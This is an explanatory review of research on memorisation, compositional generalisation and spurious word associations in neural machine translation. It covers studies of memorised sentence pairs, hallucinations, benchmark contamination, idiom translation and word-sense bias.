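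The models mostly failed to memorise plainly wrong translations, though these would need the most memorising. The corpus paired "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence that means "You spoiled the child, Matthew", and pairs like this kept low scores even after the models had gone through the training data 100 times. The highly memorised pairs deviate more subtly, as when the Dutch for "Is this a hunting game?" means only "Is this a game?". Dankers and colleagues suggest that the failure to memorise plainly wrong pairs may be one reason why models trained on messy text from the web work as well as they do.

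The corpus in this experiment was fairly clean, though, because the researchers had filtered out many suspicious pairs. When they repeated the measurement on a random, much noisier sample of one million English–Dutch pairs, many more pairs scored close to 1. *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (Dankers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, reports that 95 per cent of the correlations between surface features and the scores kept their sign on the noisier data. So the general pattern is fairly stable, but an individual pair's score depends on what else is in the corpus.

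The ranking of pairs by counterfactual memorisation also depends on how one measures success. When BLEU replaced probability as the measure, the new ranking correlated at only 0.54 with the original.

A high memorisation score does not reliably distinguish bad translations from good ones. When the researchers labelled 250 English–Dutch pairs by hand, paraphrases and inaccurate translations landed in almost the same part of the map. A developer who deleted every highly memorised pair to clean a corpus would therefore lose good free translations along with bad ones. Models also do not necessarily memorise what they should. Dankers found that sentences with idioms, proverbs and similar fixed phrases had lower memorisation scores than comparable text, even though a model can translate many of these phrases correctly only from memory.

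### What memorised pairs contribute

Dankers and colleagues tested which pairs matter by training new English–Dutch models with different parts of the map missing. They chose 55 points on the map and removed the pairs nearest to each, up to 750,000 source tokens at a time. They then measured each model's BLEU on professional translations, the probability it gave those translations, and how easily an inserted word made it produce unrelated output. Removing pairs with high counterfactual memorisation generally did the most harm, and removing pairs near the diagonal did the least.

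This doesn't quite show that memorising is good in itself. A pair has a high score when the model can't learn its translation from the rest of the corpus, so removing the pair also removes that information. The researchers found that highly memorised pairs contained more three-word sequences that occurred only once, which fits this explanation.

Training 40 models to choose the training data for one makes no sense, but a developer may be able to use the map by predicting the scores with far less compute. Dankers and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict them from 28 surface features, such as length and word frequency. After training on English–German only, its predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the measured scores in the other languages too. They then applied such a predictor to 30 million new English–Dutch pairs, drew training sets from the regions that had looked most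 useful, and compared them with a random selection of a million pairs. The models trained on selected pairs did somewhat better on the measures the selection targeted, with the largest relative gain in resistance to inserted words. The researchers call this a proof of concept, which seems right, as the models were small and the experiment covered one language pair.

### The long-tail argument

Why would a model that generalises well need to memorise anything? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a general argument. It concerns classification, where a program assigns labels such as "bird" to images, and it runs as follows:

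1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and very many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.
2. A learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations occur exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/n, so more examples of them will probably turn up in use. Others are so rare that the learner will almost certainly never meet them again.
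4. A single example doesn't reveal which kind of subpopulation it came from.
5. Subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n are numerous enough that ignoring all of them would noticeably raise the error rate.

The learner's best policy is therefore to memorise all these single examples, including many that will turn out to be useless. Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so:

error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ · E[number of single examples the learner gets wrong]

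τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the nth most common subpopulation is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

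The argument also applies to some wrong labels. Memorising a wrong label is sensible when the learner has no other evidence about the example, because the label is still its best guess, but it is unnecessary and can do harm when many similar examples contradict the label. The "Matthew" pair would fit the second case, because "She's not a child anymore" consists of common words and a model has plenty of evidence for a better translation.

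Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by 2.6, a real but modest difference. Stronger evidence comes from 1,641 cases where memorising one training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image, usually a visibly similar one. These cases involved 2.92 per cent of the test images.

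It is less clear that the theory describes translation. An image in these experiments has one correct label, while a sentence has many correct translations. A sentence also doesn't belong to a single subpopulation, because it may combine a rare word with common constructions. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which tested the theory on other language tasks, points out that earlier work on translation had assumed the theory without checking it. The removal experiment with English–Dutch pairs is at least a partial check, and its result agrees with the theory. Feldman's argument also predicts that memorised pairs help mainly with test sentences that resemble them, which the experiment doesn't show.

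Memorising a rare item might be more valuable in language than in image recognition, because speakers reuse words and phrases in new combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the general argument that a learner can combine rare items it has memorised. A model that has stored the translation of "ferryman" from one sentence could then use it in any other. But web corpora contain many errors, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that when data is very noisy, memorising wrong patterns may make a model worse.

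### When half a sentence fixes the translation

*Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) introduces a test that, unlike counterfactual memorisation, shows which part of the source triggers the stored translation. The model receives only the beginning of a training sentence. If the first 75 per cent or less is enough for the model to produce the exact translation from the corpus, the pair counts as extractive memorisation.

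Their clearest example is the English "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", which the corpus pairs with a German sentence meaning only "Why study in Peru?". The model reproduced this German sentence, even when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University", "Short" or "Summer". When they changed the first word from "Why" to "You", the translation included the courses.

The model was a large transformer trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs. Raunak and Menezes tested 208,242 of these pairs, and 520 (0.25 per cent) met the definition. They then replaced single words in the memorised sentences with others that fitted the context. The translation stayed exactly the same in 52 per cent of cases when the new word came after the decisive beginning, 17 per cent when it came within the beginning, and 8 per cent when it was the first word. One memorised pair can therefore cause mistranslations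 of many similar sentences.

The same model could often produce a better translation. Adding an exclamation mark to the start of the sentence, then removing it from the output, produced a new translation for 339 of the 520 sentences. For example, the model normally left out "Italy" when translating "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", as its training data did, but included it when the exclamation mark was added. An automatic quality score that needs no reference translation rose from 54.57 for the memorised outputs to 84.00 for the new ones.

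Extractive memorisation takes much less computation to measure than counterfactual memorisation, because it needs only one trained model, but the two measures can give different results because repetition affects them in opposite ways. Pairs that occurred twice in the corpus were about twice as likely to be extractable as pairs that occurred once. Counterfactual memorisation tends to be slightly lower for translations that occur several times, since a model that hasn't seen one copy can learn from the others. Raunak and Menezes don't establish how far the two measures identify the same sentences.

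Dankers and Raunak (2025) acknowledge in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* that users will rarely run into such cases. They found that small models trained on a larger model's translations had a 57 per cent higher rate of extractive memorisation than models of the same size trained on the original corpus.

### One extra word at the start

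A year before the work on sentence beginnings, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked memorisation to a more dramatic failure, hallucination, in which a model produces a translation whose content is detached from the source. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, they investigated whether a small change to a memorised sentence would make a model hallucinate.

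They trained ten models on random subsets of about 101,000 pairs from a German–English corpus of 160,000. For each pair, they used chrF to measure how much closer the output was to the human translation when the model had trained on that pair. They took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random pairs from the rest. Then they put one common word in front of each source sentence, trying 30 words in turn. They counted a hallucination if the original output at least somewhat resembled the human translation and the new output had almost nothing in common with the original one.

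At least one of the 30 words had this effect on 51 of the 100 memorised sentences, but on only one of the random sentences. The table also gives results for two other measures of memorisation. The totals count every successful insertion, out of 3,000 per group.

| Measure of memorisation | Memorised sentences affected | Random sentences affected | Total, memorised | Total, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
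| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match with the human translation | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

Even in the most fragile group, about 14 per cent of insertions caused a hallucination, which is still an alarming rate for adding a word like "and" or "the".

The bottom row counts a sentence as memorised if the model reproduces the human translation word for word, which is what most people would understand by memorising. By that measure the number of affected sentences is 8 against 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Raunak and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to the coarseness of the measure. This is plausible, because a pair was missing from fewer than four of the ten training sets on average, and a yes-or-no measure averaged over so few models can't rank sentences finely. Even so, the striking result depends on a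 graded notion of memorisation.

### Whether memorisation causes the fragility

Memorised sentences also tend to be longer and to contain rarer words, and such sentences might be fragile whether or not a model has memorised them. The random sentences in this experiment were not matched to the memorised ones for length and vocabulary, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memorisation from the effects of length and rare words.

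In further checks, Raunak and colleagues found that the number of hallucinations rose steadily as they raised the memorisation value required for a sentence to enter the test. When they used only pairs that had been absent from at least four training sets, which makes the values more reliable, the model hallucinated on none of the random sentences. The decoder's attention was also more concentrated when it translated memorised sentences, with an average weight of 0.35 on the last source token, against 0.25 for random ones. These results make the association between memorisation and hallucination more convincing, but unusual sentences could produce the same results.

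Better evidence comes from Dankers and colleagues, who also inserted words into sentences and looked up the memorisation score of each sentence that produced a hallucination. Hallucinations were concentrated among high-scoring sentences in models that had trained on those sentences, but not in models that had trained on other data. If unusual wording alone explained the pattern, one would expect it in both groups of models. However, the researchers had selected some of the other training data specifically to reduce hallucinations, so the models differed in more than whether they had trained on these sentences. A cleaner test would insert the same word into the same sentence and compare models that differ only in whether that sentence was in their training data.

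The size of the corpus is a further reason for caution, because a model trained on 160,000 pairs has little general ability to fall back on. In the model trained on 48.2 million pairs, the effect was nearly the opposite, and adding an exclamation mark to the start of a memorised sentence often improved the translation. Both results would make sense if a memorised translation depends on the exact beginning of the source. When the beginning changes, the model has to translate the sentence by its general procedures, which work well in a model trained on a large corpus and may fail completely in one trained on a small corpus. This is a conjecture, and the two experiments defined memorisation differently, but if it is right, the rate of 51 in 100 is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

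### Memorised translations in LLMs

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) came close to a counterfactual test for LLMs in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by adding sentence pairs to the training data instead of removing them. They first checked the training data for overlap with their test sets and dropped the roughly 10 per cent of test examples that it already contained. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, then went back to intermediate versions of the models and continued training with test pairs from the 2023 WMT competition mixed in.

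Training on the pairs raised BLEU on those tests by up to 30 points in the larger model and by about 9 in the smaller. Very little of this gain came from better translation, because the gains on the planted tests were up to 26 points larger than on the competition's 2024 tests, which the models hadn't seen. Even a single copy could affect the larger model. Copies seen early in training lost much of their influence later, while copies spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect. Source sentences without translations, or translations without sources, made little consistent difference.

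Bloomz, a multilingual LLM with about seven billion parameters, memorised test data in this way because its training data included the translation test collection FLORES. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into eight languages, including Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. It scored close to zero on other tests from English into those three languages, which it could hardly translate into despite having memorised hundreds of sentences in them.

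Changing the source text didn't reliably stop Bloomz from reproducing memorised translations. When Tan and colleagues replaced the English, French or Chinese originals with another model's translations from Portuguese, Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU into Tamil. In a few languages the replacement text shared almost no wording with the original, yet the scores were still between 20 and 60. The names of people and places had usually stayed the same, so the researchers tried changing those. Changing all the names lowered BLEU by 10 to 20 points. They propose this as a way to detect memorisation, but Llama 3.1, which had no reported training on FLORES, also lost about 10 points. Some loss is inevitable because the reference translations still contain the old names.

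*OWL* (2025) reports similar persistence in LLMs, which could still recognise or complete passages from best-selling books in ten languages fairly well after the researchers shuffled words or masked characters. Memorisation can therefore cause two opposite failures. A small dedicated model may lose a memorised translation entirely after a trivial change to the source, while an LLM may keep producing one after a change that calls for a different translation. A robustness test that only checks whether scores stay high would miss the second failure.

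Heavy memorisation also seems to reduce an LLM's general ability. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES pairs with English on one side until it had heavily memorised them. BLEU rose even for most language pairs left out of this training, by up to 16 points, because the model had learned the target sentences. But COMET fell for every pair except those with Māori or Xhosa as the target, where the original model was already very poor. The researchers suspect that the model's translations got worse for sentences it had not memorised.

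A test can reward memorisation without this being obvious. In *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), a program that copied the German training sentence closest to the correct answer scored 81.8 BLEU on test items whose translation also occurred in training. The best neural model scored 77.9. On items without such overlap, copying scored 0.0. Some of the duplicates were stock phrases, such as "Werde gekocht", an instruction to cook something, which appears 87 times in the training data across many papyri. Removing one document from the training data therefore doesn't remove the phrases it shares with others.

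Outsiders can't search the training data of the strongest LLMs, so the evidence for memorisation in these models is more indirect. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares translations of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, only one of which had published English translations. LLM output for the previously translated work shared more wording with its reference translations, and part of this gap remained even where human ratings found no difference in quality. Memorisation of the published translations could explain this, but the other work may also have been harder to translate.

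## Combining known parts: rules, idioms and inconsistent translations

Most sentences that people want translated are new, so a model can seldom reuse a whole translation it has memorised. It has to build one from words and structures that appeared in other sentences. A person who understands "red cars" and "blue balls" can easily understand "red balls", because the meaning of the phrase follows from its words and the way grammar combines them. Linguists call this property compositionality.

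Compositional generalisation is the matching ability in a translation model: translating new combinations of words and structures that each occurred in training. Researchers test several forms of it:

- Systematicity means using known words in new combinations, such as "red balls".
- Substitutivity means giving the same translation when a synonym replaces a word, as when "eggplant" replaces "aubergine".
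- Structural generalisation means handling a known structure in a new position. A model may have seen phrases like "on the table" only after objects, as in "The kid broke the cup on the table", and then have to translate "The baby in the room cried".
- Productivity means handling sentences that are longer or more deeply nested than those in the training data.

### A new word in a single sentence frame

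Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether a recurrent network could use a new word, the invented adjective "daxy", in familiar sentence frames. They trained the network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs that began with phrases such as "I am" and "they are", plus 1,000 copies of one more pair, "I am daxy" and "je suis daxiste". They then tested it on eight new sentences, including "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy". The training data contained these frames with 22 other predicates on average, but the network translated only "he is daxy" correctly.

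The network translated all eight sentences correctly when "tired" replaced "daxy", although only one of them was in its training data. The difference was that the training data used "tired" in 80 different constructions. Repeating "I am daxy" more often didn't make up for the lack of variety, since 1,000 copies worked no better than 100.

Lake and Baroni found the same pattern in an artificial language of commands such as "walk twice" and "run left", which a network had to turn into sequences of actions. The training data contained "jump" only by itself, but showed the other verbs in many combinations. The best of 180 network designs correctly executed 1.2 per cent of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. Accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent when the researchers added eight of these commands to the training data, and to 88.4 per cent when they added 32. A learner that had acquired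 a rule for "twice" would have been able to apply it to "jump" without these examples.

The "daxy" result depended heavily on the training procedure. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the test with a similar network, but updated it on small batches of sentences and stopped training when accuracy on held-out examples peaked. It translated 70.8 per cent of the "daxy" sentences correctly from English into French and 54.2 per cent from French into English, or 17 and 13 out of 24 (eight sentences in each of three training runs). The original score of one in eight therefore exaggerates the problem, though a network that had learned how French adjectives work would have made no mistakes. The "jump" commands remained hard, and the same type of network got only 12.5 per cent right.

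Some of these failures may occur before the network combines anything. In *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019) compared the encoder's state just before and just after it read the last word of sentences such as "he is very daxy". The two states had a cosine similarity of 0.949, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For ordinary adjectives such as "tall" and "fit", the similarity was between 0.855 and 0.887. Reading "daxy" hardly changed the encoder's state, so the decoder received little information about the word.

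The researchers then trained the encoder to predict which words a sentence contains before training it to translate. This raised the share of translations containing the new word from 12.25 per cent to 50 per cent. The rest of the sentence could still be wrong in those translations, but the result shows that better encoding can fix part of what looks like a missing rule.

### New combinations of common words

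Eight sentences are too few to show how common such failures are. Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) built a much larger test, called CoGnition, in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*. They took sentences of up to 20 words from short everyday stories, kept only those whose words were all among 2,000 frequent ones, and had expert translators correct machine translations of them into Chinese. This gave them 216,246 sentence pairs, with few rare words or loose translations that might cause other kinds of error.

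Li and colleagues then built 2,160 phrases, which they call compounds, from common pieces such as nouns, adjectives and modifiers, for example "the special girl" and "the dirty car he liked". More than 99 per cent of the compounds did not appear in the training data. They put each compound into five sentence frames taken from the training data, and translators judged whether the model had translated the compound correctly, ignoring errors elsewhere in the sentence. The compound translation error rate is the share of compounds translated wrongly.

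A transformer trained on 196,246 of the pairs scored 69.58 BLEU on ordinary held-out sentences but only 48.66 on the sentences with new compounds. It mistranslated the compound in 27.31 per cent of those sentences, and it mistranslated 61.62 per cent of the compounds in at least one of their five frames.

If correctness depended only on the compound, the model would translate each one correctly in all five frames or in none, and both rates would be 27 per cent. If errors were independent across sentences, about 80 per cent of compounds would be mistranslated at least once. The actual rate lies in between, so some compounds are harder than others, but the rest of the sentence often affects whether the model translates them correctly. Li and colleagues saw the same effect of context in a popular web translation service on 19 January 2021. It translated "James breaks his promise" correctly into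 Chinese, but translated "Taylor breaks his promise" as "Taylor keeps his promise".

The model was much more accurate on whole compounds that had occurred in training. It correctly translated every compound that had occurred more than ten times and 95 per cent of those that had occurred one to ten times. The frequency of the individual words had no clear effect. Longer compounds were harder, with an error rate of 4.50 per cent for compounds of a determiner and a noun and 36.63 per cent for the longest type.

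The function of the extra words mattered more than their number. Adding an adjective raised the error rate by only 2.66 percentage points, but compounds with a modifier after the noun had an error rate 19.78 points higher than those without. "The small dog" keeps its word order in Chinese, while for "the dog he liked" the model has to identify "he liked" as a modifier and move it in front of the noun. This agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that dedicated models learn to reorder words last.

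One sentence scored 61.4 BLEU even though the model translated "peanut butter on the ball" as "peanut butter on the field". The example also shows a weakness of the test. Combining phrases mechanically produces some sentences that nobody would write, and their strangeness may explain some of the errors.

### Known structures in new positions

CoGnition mostly tests new word combinations in familiar structures. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) also tests new structures, using an English–Japanese dataset called SGET. A hand-written grammar generated the English sentences and a rule-based program translated them, so the researchers knew exactly which words and structures the 43,800 training sentences contained. Each test sentence had only one accepted translation, so they could count exact matches.

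They trained a transformer from scratch on this data and fine-tuned Llama 2 (2023). The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Test sentences | Transformer | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of sentence as in training | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Known words in new combinations | 58.2 | 87.0 |
| New combinations that also need a new verb form | 40.5 | 72.7 |
| Known structures in new positions or at new depths | 45.2 | 79.4 |

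New structures were harder than new word combinations for both models. But the hardest group required a verb form that was missing from the training data, such as the present tense of a verb that appeared there only in the past tense. So the common summary that structure is harder than vocabulary holds only if we ignore word forms.

The average for structures also combines very different results. When a modifier appeared on the subject for the first time, the transformer translated 68.4 per cent of sentences correctly if the modifier was an adjective, 11.9 per cent if it was a phrase like "in the room", and 1.2 per cent if it was a relative clause. Adjectives come before the noun in both languages, while the other two follow the noun in English and precede it in Japanese. The transformer also translated 99.5 per cent of sentences correctly when they had longer strings of adjectives than it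 had seen in training, but only 10.5 per cent when they had deeper nesting of phrases like "in the room". As in CoGnition, new combinations seem to be much harder to translate when the model has to reorder them.

Llama 2 did much better on most of this, scoring 93.6 per cent on "in the room" phrases and 75.9 per cent on relative clauses on subjects. However, Kumon and colleagues warn against concluding that it is better at combining parts. Its original training text may well have contained the structures that the test treats as new, though this doesn't matter to a user who only wants a correct translation. Llama 2 is also now an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to current LLM translators.

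The researchers also checked whether unnatural sentences distorted the results, which bears on the doubt about CoGnition. Llama 2's score fell only from 80.6 to 79.1 per cent when they stopped replacing implausible nouns. But this filter was incomplete, and a dedicated translation model with no other training might be more sensitive to unnatural sentences.

### Splitting a real corpus automatically

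Researchers can avoid artificial sentences by dividing an existing corpus so that the test part contains many new combinations. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) does this with 300,000 sentences from the European Parliament. The method keeps the basic elements, or atoms, equally common in the training and test parts while making their combinations differ. For example, if the training part consists of "red cars" and "blue balls" and the test part of "red balls" and "blue cars", each word is equally frequent in both parts, but no phrase appears in both.

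For real sentences, the atoms were the dictionary forms of words and the grammatical relations between them. A compound was two words with the relation that links them, such as "workable" modifying "solution". The method measures how far the two parts differ as

D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

where p_k is the share of item k in the training part and q_k is its share in the test part. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the parts have no items in common.

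Moisio and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which gives both parts equal weight, and to 0.1 for compounds, so that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. If an item's share of the training part grows tenfold, its term in the sum grows by a factor of about 3.2 when α is 0.5, but only about 1.3 when α is 0.1.

A program then assigned the sentences one by one to the training or test part, each time maximising

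score = −|c − D_compounds| − D_atoms

where c is the difference in compounds that the researchers want. Setting c to 0 gives an easy split with mostly familiar combinations, and setting it to 1 gives a hard one.

Transformers did worse on the hard split in all four target languages. Their scores on a variant of chrF fell by about 8 per cent for German (from 54.23 to 50.12) and 4 per cent for Finnish (from 50.48 to 48.30), with losses for French and Greek in between. These losses look mild next to CoGnition's drop of 21 BLEU points, but the program left the 200 most frequent words and the rarest ones out of its calculations, so many word pairs in the hard test were still familiar.

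Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't conclusively shown that the splits measure compositional generalisation. The method also requires control over the training data, so it doesn't directly suit an LLM that has already been pretrained.

### From volatile translations to missing rules

Comparing a model's translations with one another is another way to look for missing rules. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made trivial changes to English and German sentences from past WMT tests. They deleted a common adverb, inserted a common word that fitted the context, raised a number by one to five, or changed a person's gender. The edited sentences were correctly spelt and nearly always grammatical, so noise in the input couldn't explain a bad translation.

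One German sentence reported an accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers, and the model translated this part correctly. When the researchers changed 43 to 45, the translation described "an accident involving a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

Fadaee and Monz created about 10,000 edited sentences and translated them with a recurrent network and a transformer. The new translation differed from the old one by more than ten token edits, spread over more than ten tokens, in 18 per cent of cases for the recurrent network and 13 per cent for the transformer. Annotators examined 400 random cases and found that the edit had changed the quality of the translation in 26 per cent for the recurrent network and 19 per cent for the transformer.

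These changes could improve a translation or make it worse. The model translated "Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" ("I am relieved and humble") as "I am easier and modest", but with "sehr" ("very") before "bescheiden", it correctly produced "relieved". The figures therefore measure how unpredictable the models are, and don't mean that a fifth or a quarter of the edits made a translation worse.

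Fadaee and Monz connect this volatility with compositionality by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A compositional system derives the translation of a sentence from its parts and the way they fit together.
2. "Mary is 10 years old" and "Mary is 11 years old" have the same structure and differ in only one part.
3. A compositional system would therefore translate both in nearly the same way, whether or not the translation was accurate.
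4. The tested models often translate such pairs very differently.
5. Their volatility is therefore a side effect of not being compositional.

The conclusion is less certain than the observation because Fadaee and Monz didn't test compositionality separately. They say only that they "suspect" the connection.

The third step is vulnerable because most sentences have several good translations. If a model gives two of them almost the same probability, a small change anywhere in the source can make beam search switch from one to the other. The model would then seem volatile even if it had encoded every part of the sentence correctly. Such switching could explain harmless rewording, but not the example of the 45-year-old coach.

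A model can also be consistent because it always applies a wrong rule, such as the word-order rule for German.

### When a translation should depend on its context

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, question the assumption behind such tests that the translation of a part shouldn't depend on anything outside it, which they call local compositionality. Arithmetic works this way, since 3 + 5 is 8 wherever it occurs, but natural language often doesn't. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the first half of the sentence shows that the dates are probably fruit. A model that always translated "she liked dates" in the same way would be consistent, but it would sometimes choose the wrong meaning of "dates".

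The researchers call the looser alternative global compositionality. The meaning of the whole still comes from its parts and structure, but the meaning of a part may depend on the rest of the sentence. This allows almost any dependence on context, including the kind that turns an extra passenger or two into a 45-year-old coach, so a useful test has to separate helpful uses of context from harmful ones.

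Dankers and colleagues trained English–Dutch transformers on one million, about nine million and 69 million sentence pairs to find out how often models depart from local translation. In one test, they joined two unrelated sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. In another, they swapped the terms within 20 British and American pairs, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant" or "doughnut" and "donut".

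The models were inconsistent in both tests, often changing parts of the translation far from the edit. Those trained on more data were more consistent, which is in tension with the usual view that compositionality lets a learner manage with few examples.

The researchers then examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand, which neither side of the argument can do without. In the tests of new combinations, the differences were of these kinds:

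| Difference between the two translations | Share |
|---|---|
| One translation contains an error that the other doesn't | 40% |
| Rewording, with both equally good or bad | 38% |
| Different readings of an ambiguous source | 16% |
| Punctuation and other formatting | 6% |

Inconsistency of 40 per cent is far too much to dismiss as natural variation, even though inconsistent translations are often not mistakes. In the synonym tests, only 24 per cent of the inconsistencies concerned the synonym itself. Some translations of one test sentence, about a king eating a doughnut, replaced the doughnut with a donkey.

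Even the harmless rewordings seemed to serve no purpose. Dankers and colleagues looked for signs that switching between British and American spelling had prompted a change of style, and found none. This is better explained by near-ties, where a model scores two translations almost equally, than by good use of context.

Inconsistencies were more often outright errors in models trained on less data, and mostly rewordings in models trained on more. Volatility is therefore a more reliable sign of errors for languages with little parallel text than for English and Dutch, with tens of millions of sentence pairs.

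### Idioms and the opposite mistake

A model that translates an idiom by combining the translations of its words gets it wrong. In Dutch, "raining cats and dogs" would become "het regent katten en honden", which makes no sense to a Dutch reader. The model has to store the meaning of the whole phrase while still translating "cats" and "dogs" normally elsewhere.

Dankers and colleagues tracked how models translated 20 English idioms into Dutch during training. Each idiom occurred at least 200 times in the full corpus, and more than 80 per cent of its Dutch translations there were not literal. The researchers counted a model's translation as literal if it contained a telltale word. For example, a translation of "by heart" was literal if it contained "hart", the Dutch for "heart", because the Dutch expression is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head").

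The models went through three stages. At first their output consisted of frequent Dutch words unrelated to the source, so the telltale words were absent. Literal translations then rose to a peak, and finally declined as the models began to memorise the idiomatic translations. The models evidently learn the general rule before its exceptions. The first two stages match what Voita and colleagues saw in other language pairs, where models imitated the target language before they translated word by word.

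Checking for a telltale word is a rough way to detect literal translations, because a translation that leaves out the idiom doesn't contain "hart" either. The decline in literal translations may therefore make the models' later progress look somewhat better than it was.

Context affected how often the models translated idioms literally. They did so more often in artificial sentences than in natural ones, and nearly always when ten random words surrounded the idiom. Models need some sensitivity to context, because the same words can be meant literally, as in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". But some of the artificial sentences, such as "the king that said 'I knew the formula by heart'", make sense only with the idiomatic reading.

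A later study, *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022), examines idioms, which models do seem to translate too compositionally. In the 2025 thesis, which also covers ready-made translation models for several language pairs, Dankers concludes that models often translate idioms word for word and make errors as a result. For example, "My grandfather has kicked the bucket" should become "Mijn grootvader is overleden" ("My grandfather has died"). Dankers's conclusion agrees with the low counterfactual memorisation of sentences that contain fixed phrases.

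Developers probably can't fix this by adjusting a single component. Experiments in the thesis, mainly on classification tasks, also found that memorisation was spread over many layers and intertwined with generalisation.

In the English–Dutch experiments, the models trained on the most data were the most consistent and also the least literal with idioms, though they still made both kinds of mistake. This may be surprising, since following general rules more strictly could make a model worse at idioms. The progress with idioms would hardly be visible from a consistency score alone, because a system that always produced the literal "katten en honden" would be perfectly consistent.

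## Misleading word associations: ambiguous words, gender and pronouns

A translation model needs context to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, but it can rely on the wrong part of that context. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) report that Google Translate rendered "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as the German "Quelle" (a water source) instead of "Frühling" (the season). When they removed "hot", the translation was correct. They suspected that "hot spring" was usually paired with "Quelle" in the training data, and that the system followed this association even though the year rules out that meaning.

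A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right translation in the training data without being the reason it is right. The same word can be a good cue in one sentence and a misleading one in another. A model should use "hot" to translate "spring" in "They bathed in the hot spring", but it is a fault if the model still follows "hot" when the rest of the sentence settles the meaning. Researchers can test for this by changing the cue without changing the correct translation, for example by deleting "hot", and checking that the model's choice stays the same. They can also change the word that decides the meaning and check that the translation changes with it.

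When one cue usually works, training does little to make a model use others. Suppose 98 of 100 training sentences with "hot spring" are about water. A model that uses only "hot", and gives "Quelle" a probability of 0.98 and "Frühling" 0.02, has an average loss of about 0.10 on this word. Using the rest of the sentence could reduce the loss by at most that much, which is far less than the loss of 0.84 for "It is raining" in the earlier example.

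### Measuring the bias towards a wrong sense

Emelin and colleagues tested whether simple word counts from the training corpus could predict a model's mistakes. They chose English nouns with unrelated meanings that German expresses with different nouns, and used two corpora, one of film subtitles and one of news. The method has four steps:

1. List the senses of each noun with their German translations. The researchers took these from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and corrected them by hand.
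2. Find the training sentences that contain the noun, and use an alignment program to see which German word translates it. This shows which sense the noun has in each sentence.
3. Collect the other English words in these sentences. Each is an attractor of the sense it occurs with. In the subtitles, the most frequent attractors of "spring" included "summer" and "winter" for the season, and "hot" and "water" for the water source.
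4. Score how strongly each attractor is associated with each sense.

They tried two scores for the last step. One was simply the number of times the word and the sense occurred together. The other was pointwise mutual information, which compares that number with what chance would produce. For a word w and a sense s, its usual form is

PMI(w, s) = log [ P(w, s) / (P(w) P(s)) ]

The common "positive" version replaces negative values with zero, so it counts only words that occur with a sense more often than expected by chance. The paper's formula for this version omits the logarithm, which may be a misprint. Without the logarithm, the replacement has no effect, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative.

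The bias of a whole sentence S towards a sense is the average over its words:

B(S, s) = (1/|S|) Σ_i score(w_i, s)

Finally, they subtracted the bias towards the correct sense from the bias towards the strongest wrong one. As an invented example, suppose "hot" occurs 400 times with the water source and 30 times with the season, "1988" occurs 20 times with the season only, and the other words have no counts. The sentence about John has ten words, so its bias is 400/10 = 40 towards the water source and (30 + 20)/10 = 5 towards the season. The difference is 35, which favours the wrong translation.

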